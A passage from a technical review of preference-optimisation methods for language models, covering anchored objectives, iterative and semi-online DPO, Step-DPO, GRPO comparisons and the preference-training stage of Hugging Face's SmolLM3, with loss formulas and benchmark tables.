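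In practice, it is hard to know how the preferred answers compare with the model's own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring both with a reward model and choosing APO-zero or APO-down for each pair, but did not try this. APO-zero is the natural choice when a small model learns from the answers of much larger ones. Hugging Face later used it to train SmolLM3.

### Later methods called "anchored"

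Several later methods use "anchor" to mean something other than a constraint on whether each answer becomes more or less likely. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues) uses an anchor to estimate how uncertain the annotations are. In *ADPO* (anchored direct preference optimisation; Wang, 2025), the anchor is a reference model. ADPO subtracts each candidate answer's log-probability under the anchor from its log-probability under the model being trained, divides the result by a temperature τ, and converts these values into a probability distribution over the candidates. Training brings this distribution close to a target $q$, which can rank more than two answers and express uncertainty.

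For two answers, with $q$ as the probability that the first is better, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = \log(1+e^{z}) - q\,z, \qquad z = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

If $q = 1$, this is the DPO loss with β = 1/τ. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it is the same for models A and B. ADPO therefore keeps the property that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wanted to remove.

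In an early version of the paper, Wang reports gains of 12 to 93% over "standard DPO" in 12 synthetic tests with noisy or shifted data. Tiny networks of 8,000 to 260,000 parameters chose among four candidates and were scored by the probability they gave to the best one. Under the heaviest noise, the baseline scored 0.375 with soft labels and 0.418 with hard labels, while ADPO scored 0.725 and 0.675. But this baseline has no reference model, unlike DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it. ADPO with hard labels is ordinary DPO, so most of the gain comes from using a reference model, which in these tests was first trained on clean data.

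With ADPO, training on a ranking of all four candidates together gave the best score in 11 of the 12 tests. Replacing the anchor with the current model every five epochs improved results by 5 to 11% in three of four noisy online tests. When the model was trained to copy a teacher from fixed data, whether a fixed or a moving anchor worked better depended on the task. By January 2026 Wang had posted a seventh version of the paper, which derives the method from KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

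GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimisation), which Cho, Kim and Kim propose, has an anchor that moves at every step. It starts from SimPO's length-normalised margin. For each batch of pairs, GAPO makes a copy of the current model and shifts its parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest. It then measures how far each pair's margin drops in the shifted copy. With Γ as this drop, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Gamma-\gamma)$, and each pair has the weight

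$$w = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma)$$

GAPO gives a smaller weight to a pair whose margin drops sharply, on the theory that the preference is fragile and may come from a wrong label. Each pair's gradient still points in the same direction as SimPO's, so GAPO changes only how much each pair counts, and both answers can still become less likely.

To test the theory, Cho, Kim and Kim reversed the labels of 20% of the pairs. By the end of the first epoch, the reversed pairs weighed 17% less on average than the others, and they made up 30% of the 20% of pairs with the lowest weights. GAPO therefore reduces the influence of wrong labels but is far from identifying them. After training on such data, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with GAPO, 25.1% with SimPO and 27.4% with Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels.

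With the original labels, they report these scores:

| Starting model | Test | DPO | SimPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 35.7 |
| | GSM8K | 41.8 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| | GSM8K | 55.5 | 53.0 | 56.0 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures for DPO and SimPO are identical to those of Meng and colleagues. But Cho, Kim and Kim also repeated the Mistral comparison with three more random seeds, and GAPO averaged 34.5% against SimPO's 31.4%. On GSM8K, GAPO closed most of the gap between SimPO and DPO with Mistral. With Llama, it scored half a point higher than DPO, well within the sampling error. Each GAPO step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step because of the extra computation. When Cho, Kim and Kim trained SimPO for a second epoch to compensate, it reached 33.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, 2.7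 points below GAPO after one epoch.

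## Preference training for mathematics, in rounds and online

In mathematics, a program can label preference pairs by checking each solution's final answer against the known answer. A developer samples several solutions from the model being trained, pairs a correct one with an incorrect one, trains on the pairs, and repeats with the improved model. The developer doesn't need a judge to rank the solutions or a stronger model to write them. Some labels are wrong because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer.

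### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied this procedure to Llama 2 70B Chat with about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones, in case the model had found none, and dropped problems that the model always solved. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones in order, returning to the start of a list when it ran out, until they had ten pairs per problem. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

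Their loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The second term is the SFT loss on the preferred solution, averaged over its tokens. After some tuning, Pang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1. Each round uses the previous round's model as the reference model, so all implicit rewards start again from zero.

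Cho and colleagues warned that an SFT term can overwhelm DPO, but dividing by length makes this one much weaker. For a solution of 200 tokens, it pushes the log-probability up with a strength of 1/200 (0.005), while DPO's push starts at β/2 (0.05). The two are equal at a reward margin of about 3, so the SFT term matters most late in training, when DPO's push has weakened.

Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both controls in the table used the same data as the first round.

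| Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Control: SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Control: DPO without the likelihood term | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Both terms, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

On every test, the first-round gain is close to the sum of the two controls' gains. On GSM8K, SFT gained 9.6 points, DPO gained 6.2, and the combination gained 17.5. SFT produced nearly all of the gain on MATH, while DPO produced most of the gain on ARC-Challenge. Pang and colleagues call the likelihood term crucial, which is true for the two mathematics tests but less so for ARC-Challenge's science questions.

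Running SFT and then DPO gave 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH, both lower than DPO alone.

The log-probabilities explain part of this. SFT on correct solutions raised the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions almost equally, presumably because the same model had written both in the same style. On GSM8K, DPO alone widened the margin between them but made the correct solutions less likely, which is likelihood displacement. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Displacement is not the whole explanation, because on MATH the correct solutions became slightly more likely under DPO alone and accuracy still did not improve.

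A further control tested whether the second round helped only because it supplied more pairs. With twice as many pairs from the original model, one round reached 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. So most of the second round's gain came from sampling and training again with the improved model.

The gains shrank quickly, and the last half point on GSM8K is within sampling error. Every round used the same problems, and a better model makes fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Challenge, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, even though Pang and colleagues made sampling more random in the last round to get more wrong answers.

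The scores are now dated. Llama 2 was weak at mathematics even for 2024, and Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3 describes MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, as largely saturated by reasoning models. Even before this training, Llama 2 could reach 70.7% on GSM8K by taking the most frequent of 32 answers, which is close to the first round's score with single answers. The controls are still useful because few later papers separate the effect of imitating correct solutions from that of contrasting them with wrong ones.

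### Pairs that differ in one step

A solution with a wrong result may be correct for its first five steps. DPO on whole solutions then lowers the probability of those steps along with the mistake. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, avoid this by moving the correct steps into the prompt. If the first error is in step $k$, the loss compares only two versions of that step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

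Here $s_{<k}$ stands for the correct steps before the error, $s_l$ for the wrong step and $s_w$ for a correct replacement.

To build the pairs, Lai and colleagues had the model number its steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. GPT-4 or a person checked the steps in order until finding the first mistake. The model then wrote several new continuations from the last correct step. The first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the preferred step, unless a further check found an error in it.

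In the earlier example about pens, the pair would be "12 × 3 = 36" and "12 × 3 = 38". The loss would exclude the text after the calculation, so it would no longer push down the probability of shared words such as "sold".

Lai and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH, using 5,000 pairs for each and starting from Qwen2 models already trained with SFT on 299,000 worked solutions.

| Model | After SFT | DPO | Step-DPO |
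|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The sampling error is about 0.7 points, so chance could explain the lead over DPO on the small model but is less likely to explain it on the large one. With 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised the MATH scores of all eight models tested by 1.0 to 3.0 points, and their GSM8K scores by at most 1.6. These gains are much smaller than those Pang and colleagues reported, partly because most of the models had just been trained on many correct solutions.

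Part of Step-DPO's advantage over DPO comes from extra information, since DPO needs only the final result and Step-DPO also needs someone to find the mistake. *Step-DPO* favours steps written by the model itself over GPT-4's corrections, but the evidence is weak, as the model's own steps gave 55.8% on MATH and GPT-4's gave 55.1%. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the method from the first wrong step to every step, using scores that a reward model assigns automatically.

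Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, also divide answers into parts, but by function, without looking for an error. They started with preference pairs from Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in three segments: a fuller version of the question, the reasoning steps and a final answer. HiPO (hierarchical preference optimisation) calculates a DPO loss for each segment and adds these to the loss for the whole answer, with adjustable weights. Kachroo and colleagues trained in three stages, putting most weight first on the question, then on the reasoning, and finally on both.

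| Model | Test | Before | DPO | HiPO, third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.8 | 90.1 |
| | MATH-500 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 81.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| | MATH-500 | 47.1 | 48.3 | 47.3 |

Across five mathematics tests, the third stage raised Qwen's average by 4.2 points but lowered Llama's by 1.3. Llama's average was highest after the first stage, at 1.8 points above its starting value. Training on the final-answer segment alone made both models worse, which suggests that learning to state a result without the preceding work does not help a model find it.

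HiPO's large gain on Qwen may not come from its separate losses. The DPO model in the comparison was trained on the original Stack Exchange answers, while the HiPO model was trained on GPT-4.1's rewritten versions. Kachroo and colleagues report no results for ordinary DPO on the rewritten answers, so the gain could instead come from GPT-4.1's clearer text or from a format that suits the tests.

### Sampling new answers more often

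In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, a round could last 5,000 updates, and by the end the model was quite different from the one that had written the answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by updating the copy of the model that writes answers to the latest weights after every $s$ training updates. Training is online when $s = 1$ and offline when the original model writes all the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues call anything in between semi-online training.

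The offline pairs are also on-policy at the start, since the starting model wrote them, but they become outdated as it learns. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect harm from this: a model trained on fixed pairs cannot discover good solutions outside them. The model may also start making new kinds of mistakes that none of the old pairs contain.

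Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection that includes many competition problems. For DPO, they randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, skipping problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. They ran GRPO only online, with eight solutions per problem. They averaged scores over 50 solutions to each test problem.

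| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO scored 5.0 points higher than offline DPO on Math500, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6, less than the reported standard error of either. Offline DPO also came last of the trained models on the other two tests. Refreshing the weights used to generate answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after each update. With batches of 64, the model trained on at most 6,400 pairs between refreshes, compared with up to 80,000 in a round by Pang and colleagues. A longer interval also saves time, because many machines can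 generate answers in parallel without waiting for new weights.

The mathematics runs differed in their reference models as well as in the age of the answers. Online and semi-online DPO updated the reference during training, while offline DPO kept the original. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in online DPO, training became unstable, the solutions shrank to a few words and accuracy fell. Short solutions were more often correct at the start of training, so the preferred answers tended to be shorter and the model learnt to write short solutions. However, GRPO matched online DPO while keeping its reference fixed, so a gain of this size does not require updating the reference.

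The chat experiment gives cleaner evidence because every run kept its reference model fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the sampled answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring formed a pair. In this table, GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
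|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO scored 30 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 points higher on Arena-Hard. It scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard, so neither objective is clearly better for chat. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates had worked for mathematics but made chat training unstable. With only 1,000 prompts, the model would have trained on the whole set three times before the answers were refreshed.

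The 83% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo probably overstates how good the 8-billion-parameter model's answers are. Online training gives a model many chances to learn which answers the reward model scores highly, and the judges may share some of the reward model's biases. The answers also got longer during training, though the AlpacaEval 2 scores correct for length. The same online DPO model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0.

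Lanchantin and colleagues largely avoided this loss by mixing the two kinds of prompt in every batch, with the checker scoring mathematics and the reward model scoring chat. The resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1% on Arena-Hard. Training on chat first and mathematics second also worked, scoring 54.7% on Math500 and 62.3% on Arena-Hard. In the reverse order, the Math500 score dropped to 33.3%.

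In every online and semi-online mathematics run, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply, meaning the model's solutions became less varied. A bonus for higher entropy did not reliably prevent this. Both DPO and GRPO need a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so this loss of variety could eventually leave them with little to learn from.

### Why online DPO and GRPO gave similar results

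The similarity is less surprising when one compares the gradients. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, they differ only in the positive weights on each pair. Suppose a group of $K$ solutions contains $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect ones, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average gradients of their log-probabilities. GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{n/m}$ for a correct solution and $-\sqrt{m/n}$ for an incorrect one, so its update direction is

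$$\frac{1}{K}\left(m\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;\bar g_+ - n\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\;\bar g_-\right) = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

For a single pair, DPO's direction has the same form, $g_w-g_l$ times a weight. This weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. GRPO's weight depends on how evenly the group is split between correct and incorrect solutions. It is 0.43 when two of eight solutions are correct and 0.5 when four are.

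If the reference is refreshed before every update, as in the online mathematics runs, both implicit rewards are zero when the gradient is computed, so DPO's weight is always β/2. Online DPO is then, up to a constant factor, the same as GRPO with one correct and one incorrect solution. Lanchantin and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but this changes only the size of the weight.

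*It Takes Two* (2025) uses the same connection to propose groups of two for GRPO. It treats GRPO as an estimate of the contrast between correct and incorrect answers and argues that a larger group only makes the estimate less noisy. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four solutions per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. In DPO, pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one made no substantial difference.

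The equivalence does not extend to offline DPO. The formula is the same, but the average is over pairs that the current model might never generate. Training on these old pairs may also stall as their weights shrink, even though the model still makes other mistakes.

The age of the pairs may also explain why the likelihood term mattered so much in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues added such a term to online and semi-online DPO and saw no benefit, because the correct solutions had not become much less likely without it. When the pairs are refreshed often, DPO has less time to make the same solutions less likely, and the next correct solutions are ones the current model can produce. This would suggest that the details of the objective matter most when the pairs are old, but the two papers used different models and problems, so it remains an inference.

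Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and compared DPO only with GRPO. They did not test whether an anchored objective such as APO-zero would narrow the gap between offline and online training.

### Evidence from 2026

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that DPO in rounds consistently beat offline DPO, measured by win rate against an SFT model. It points to better labels as a second cause, besides fresh answers. The iterative method first trains a separate preference model on the original pairs, then uses it to label new answers. This model ranked the new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. In mathematics, the checker supplies such labels, so online training also gives the model new information about which of its solutions are correct.

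Reinforcement learning may not need answers from the very latest model. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO strictly online because they saw no clear theory for using older answers. Yao and colleagues argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that methods like GRPO can learn from older answers if the developer limits the size of the updates and chooses the data carefully.

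*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this on GSM8K with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Each batch of 256 solutions was used for 32 updates, so the last update used solutions from a model 32 updates old. GRPO usually corrects for the age of the solutions by multiplying each token's term by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits the effect of this ratio once it has moved more than 20% from 1. The table shows the accuracy of two runs with each method.

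| Treatment of old solutions | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio with clipping | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| No correction | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Ratio without clipping | 48.0 | 46.3 |

Training on fresh solutions gave 52.6%, so the delay did not measurably lower the score when the ratio was clipped. Without clipping, the score fell by 3.5 to 6.3 points. Using the unclipped ratio did no better than ignoring the age of the solutions, because a few tokens whose probability had changed a lot dominated the update. The effect of old data on GRPO therefore depends on the objective as well as the delay.

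Moderate delays have since become common. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a default delay of eight updates when comparing GRPO with other methods, and up to 128 in harder tests. Semi-online DPO has also spread beyond text. *SVSR* (2026) uses it to train models that reason about images. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it to design proteins, citing the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that semi-online DPO works as well as online training. In the protein work, programs that predict a protein's properties replace the mathematics checker, and the model alternates between generating a large batch of candidates and training on the resulting pairs.

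## SmolLM3, a small reasoning model trained with an anchored objective

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested anchored objectives on a finished chat model, with few mathematical questions. Hugging Face ran a bigger trial with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model released in July 2025, using APO-zero for its preference training. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company's long account of the work, followed in October. It concludes that preference optimisation makes models helpful and also "teaches them to reason better". The experiments show a large gain in instruction following, but the evidence on reasoning is much weaker.

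### Training before the preference stage

SmolLM3 can either write out a long chain of reasoning before its answer (extended mode) or answer straight away (direct mode). The user chooses the mode with a flag in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation.

Hugging Face's launch post, *SmolLM3* (2025), describes the earlier stages of training. Pretraining used 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. Training on a further 100 billion tokens extended the model's context length from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Reasoning mid-training then made four passes through 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, some of it generated by DeepSeek-R1. SFT followed, with four passes through 1.8 billion tokens, of which 0.8 billion were for the extended mode. Some tasks, such as everyday conversation, had few examples with reasoning, so Qwen3-32B generated more.

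Much of the reasoning ability came from mid-training. Hugging Face ran SFT on the same small dataset with and without mid-training first. With mid-training, the extended mode's scores on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, nearly tripled. Its score on GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions, rose by 10 points. The direct mode also gained 4 to 6 points on reasoning tests. Mid-training and SFT both teach by imitation, so SmolLM3 could already reason at length before it was trained on preference pairs.

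### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

Hugging Face used the preference pairs from Tülu 3 for the direct mode. The extended mode needed its own pairs because, in early SFT experiments, data for one mode had hardly affected the other, except on LiveCodeBench and IFEval. Hugging Face knew of no preference data with visible reasoning, so it had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answer the Tülu 3 prompts with their reasoning written out. It used the larger model's answer as the preferred one and the smaller model's as the rejected one, which produced more than 250,000 pairs.

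The method assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, without a judge to compare the two answers or a program to check them. This is probably true of most pairs but not all. Both models may solve an easy problem or fail a hard one, and the pair still trains SmolLM3 to prefer Qwen3-32B's way of writing.

SmolLM3's preference pairs resemble the Stronger Preferred dataset, on which SFT beat every contrastive objective that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried. In that dataset the model being trained had written the rejected answers, so training pushed it away from harmless features of its own style. Both answers in SmolLM3's pairs come from the Qwen3 family, whose developers trained the smallest models to imitate the largest, so they should differ less in style and more in quality. APO-zero also suits these pairs because a much larger model wrote the preferred answers.

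### Choosing the loss

Hugging Face compared several losses, including DPO, on a smaller dataset. The prompts came from a part of Tülu 3's preference data for training models to follow precise instructions. The direct mode used the original answers, and the extended mode used new answers from the two Qwen models. Hugging Face trained for one epoch with each loss, then measured instruction following on IFEval and looked for side effects on other tests, such as AIME 2025.

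APO-zero scored 15 to 20 points higher than the SFT checkpoint on IFEval and had the best overall results on the tests outside the training data. The IFEval gain is too large to be chance, but IFEval tests the kind of task that the preference pairs were meant to teach.

APO-zero's lead over the other losses is less certain. Hugging Face presents the comparison mainly in charts and reports no spread across random seeds, so readers cannot tell how much the ranking would change if the runs were repeated. It also tuned the learning rate and β only after choosing APO-zero, so other losses might have done better at different settings, as DPO did in the experiments by Qu and colleagues.

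### Learning rate, β and the number of pairs

SFT used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. For APO-zero, Hugging Face tried rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. A rate of about a tenth of the SFT rate improved both modes, but higher rates made the extended mode worse. The direct mode did best at 5 × 10⁻⁶, mostly because of one benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Hugging Face chose 10⁻⁶ for the final model. It advises other developers to search between a fifth and a twentieth of their SFT rate. For SmolLM3, a fifth would have been 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the range that harmed the extended mode.

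The experiments covered β values from 0.01 to 0.99, and both modes did best at 0.1. The direct mode was not very sensitive to β, but values below 0.1 could leave the model worse than the SFT checkpoint.

Hugging Face explains this result by saying that a low β keeps the model close to the reference model and a high β lets it follow the preference data more closely. This contradicts the DPO derivation, in which β multiplies the penalty for moving away from the reference model. β has the same effect in APO-zero. A change of 20 in an answer's log-probability at β = 0.1 weakens the gradient as much as a change of 200 at β = 0.01, so a low β lets the model move much further.

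The results also fit this reading better. If a low β had kept the model close to the SFT checkpoint, the model should have scored about as well as that checkpoint. It scored worse, which suggests that it had moved too far. Hugging Face's mistaken warning that high values of β may erase abilities learnt in SFT could lead developers who see such losses to lower β, when they should first try raising it.

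The number of pairs mattered less than the learning rate. Hugging Face tested datasets of 2,000 to 340,000 pairs and found that performance stayed fairly stable, though the extended mode got somewhat worse above 100,000. The final training run used 169,000 pairs, so a smaller dataset might have been better for that mode.

### Long texts and model merging

After preference training, SmolLM3 did worse on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts. Hugging Face traced the drop to reasoning mid-training, not to APO-zero. The preference data could do little to reverse it, because Hugging Face had limited the examples to 24,000 tokens each and most of its reasoning data was shorter.

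It repaired the loss without further training, by merging models. First it combined several checkpoints from the APO stage into one. Then it averaged the result with an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well, parameter by parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{APO}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{mid}}$$

The merged model matched the base model's RULER scores on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The earlier checkpoint came from mid-training. Hugging Face counts the long-text stage as part of mid-training, so the checkpoint presumably predates the training on reasoning data that weakened long-text performance. The released model is the merged one, so its test scores don't measure the effect of APO-zero alone.

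### Reinforcement learning after APO

Hugging Face released SmolLM3 without reinforcement learning, mainly because it lacked time, and later tried a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It trained the direct mode on part of Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematical problems with verified answers. Rewards and test scores rose, but the answers also got longer. The direct mode began to produce long chains of reasoning interrupted by "Wait", much like the extended mode.

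This was a cheap way to earn the reward. Before GRPO, the median answer to an AIME 2025 problem was about 2,000 tokens long in the direct mode and 16,000 in the extended mode. The model already knew how to reason at length, and GRPO rewarded correct answers without charging for their length. Hugging Face therefore added a length penalty from an earlier method, DAPO:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L - C \\[2pt] \dfrac{L - C - |y|}{C} & L - C < |y| \le L \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

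Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $L$ is the maximum length and $C$ is the number of tokens over which the penalty grows. With $L$ = 3,000 and $C$ = 500, an answer of 2,500 tokens incurs no penalty, one of 2,750 loses half a point and one of more than 3,000 loses a whole point.

Hugging Face tried limits from 1,500 to 4,000 tokens and found the best compromise between accuracy and length at 2,500 to 3,000. With that penalty, GRPO nearly doubled the direct mode's accuracy on AIME 2025 compared with APO. The released model scores 9.3% in this mode. If the checkpoint before GRPO was about as good, accuracy rose to somewhat under 19%, a gain of fewer than three correct answers on AIME's 30 problems. Averaging 64 attempts at each problem removes most of the random variation from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

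GRPO training started from a model that had already been through APO, and it added mathematical problems, checked answers and fresh samples, so the result doesn't show that GRPO is twice as good an objective. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched GRPO when it had the same advantages. Hugging Face did not manage to train both modes together with GRPO, because each needed its own length penalty and training became unstable.

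A strong teacher can also help a small model more directly, by grading the small model's own answers instead of supplying preferred ones. This is called on-policy distillation. Hugging Face cites results from Qwen's developers, who tested it on a model already trained on a fixed set of teacher answers. Starting from that model's score of 42.8% on AIME 2025, reinforcement learning reached 55.5%, while on-policy distillation reached 65.5% with a tenth of the computing time. The teacher and the small model normally have to split text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of teacher.

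### Did preference training improve reasoning?

The figures most likely to mislead are the scores of the two modes. The model card, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, lists these among others:

| Test | Direct mode | Extended mode |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 36.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.2 | 30.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 41.7 |
| IFEval | 76.7 | 71.2 |

Both columns come from the same released model, after the same preference training. The gap on AIME shows how much the model gains from reasoning at length, which it had learned largely by imitation. Attributing any of that gain to APO-zero would require the extended mode's scores from before and after the preference stage.

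Hugging Face reports that mathematics, science and coding improved after that stage. But the experiment with different numbers of pairs suggests that the model was learning to make better use of what it already knew. Training on 2,000 pairs improved on SFT, and larger datasets added little. That is few examples for learning new mathematics, though it may be enough for learning to finish an answer, keep to the question or check a result. Such changes make a model more accurate, so "reason better" is a fair description of the scores, but a less convincing one of what the model learnt.

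A similar improvement appeared without an anchored objective. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained SmolLM3's published SFT checkpoint with length-normalised DPO. They used Tülu 3's pairs in one run and their own dataset, UltraMix, in another. To build UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's set, they selected pairs from five public datasets based on prompt quality, task type and whether a separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference.

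| SmolLM3 | After SFT | DPO on Tülu 3 pairs | DPO on UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| MATH | 24.0 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| MuSR | 40.9 | 45.7 | 46.2 |
| IFEval | 68.5 | 70.2 | 72.8 |

The six-point gain on GSM8K is several times the sampling error, so preference training can raise this model's scores on reasoning tests without APO-zero. Djuhera and colleagues did not include APO-zero, so it is unknown whether it would have done better on the same pairs.

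IFEval scores rose far less here than the 15 to 20 points in Hugging Face's experiment, most likely because Hugging Face trained only on instruction-following prompts in that comparison, while the DPO runs used broad mixtures. The released SmolLM3, also trained on a broad mixture, scores 76.7 in the direct mode, about 8 points above the SFT score in the table. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different test software, but the released model probably gained less from its preference stage than the model in the early experiment did.

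Hugging Face also cites results for Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, in which a DPO stage after SFT raised the MATH-500 score from 89.3 to 93.6 and the AIME 2024 score from 43.3 to 50.0. The AIME gain amounts to two problems, much less than the gain from two earlier stages of imitation, which took the score from 10.0 to 43.3.

In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri tried to reproduce SmolLM3's recipe on Llama 3.2 1B, using Hugging Face's data for each stage, but had less success with reasoning. After APO, the GSM8K score in the extended mode was still 37%. IFEval scores rose from 46–52% to 55–61%, depending on the mode. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems then raised GSM8K to 61–72%.

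In Siri's experiment, the extended mode's score on GPQA Diamond also fell from 27% to 21% after APO. Both scores are compatible with guessing, which would give 25% on average, because the test has only 198 questions with four options each. Siri treats the drop as the clearest sign of harm, but the flat GSM8K result is more informative. The experiment was not quite a fair test of the recipe, because Siri saved memory by cutting the maximum length from 24,000 tokens to about 8,000 and removing longer pairs. These tended to be the ones with extended reasoning, so the remaining data favoured short answers that follow a format.

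Neither Hugging Face nor Djuhera and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred answers alone as a control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. APO-zero also makes Qwen3-32B's answers more likely, so some of its benefit may come from simply imitating a model ten times SmolLM3's size. But SmolLM3's SFT data already contained answers by Qwen3-32B, so further imitation might have added little. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, discuss experiments that include this control on similar pairs.

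## Imitation against contrast in delta learning and Olmo 3

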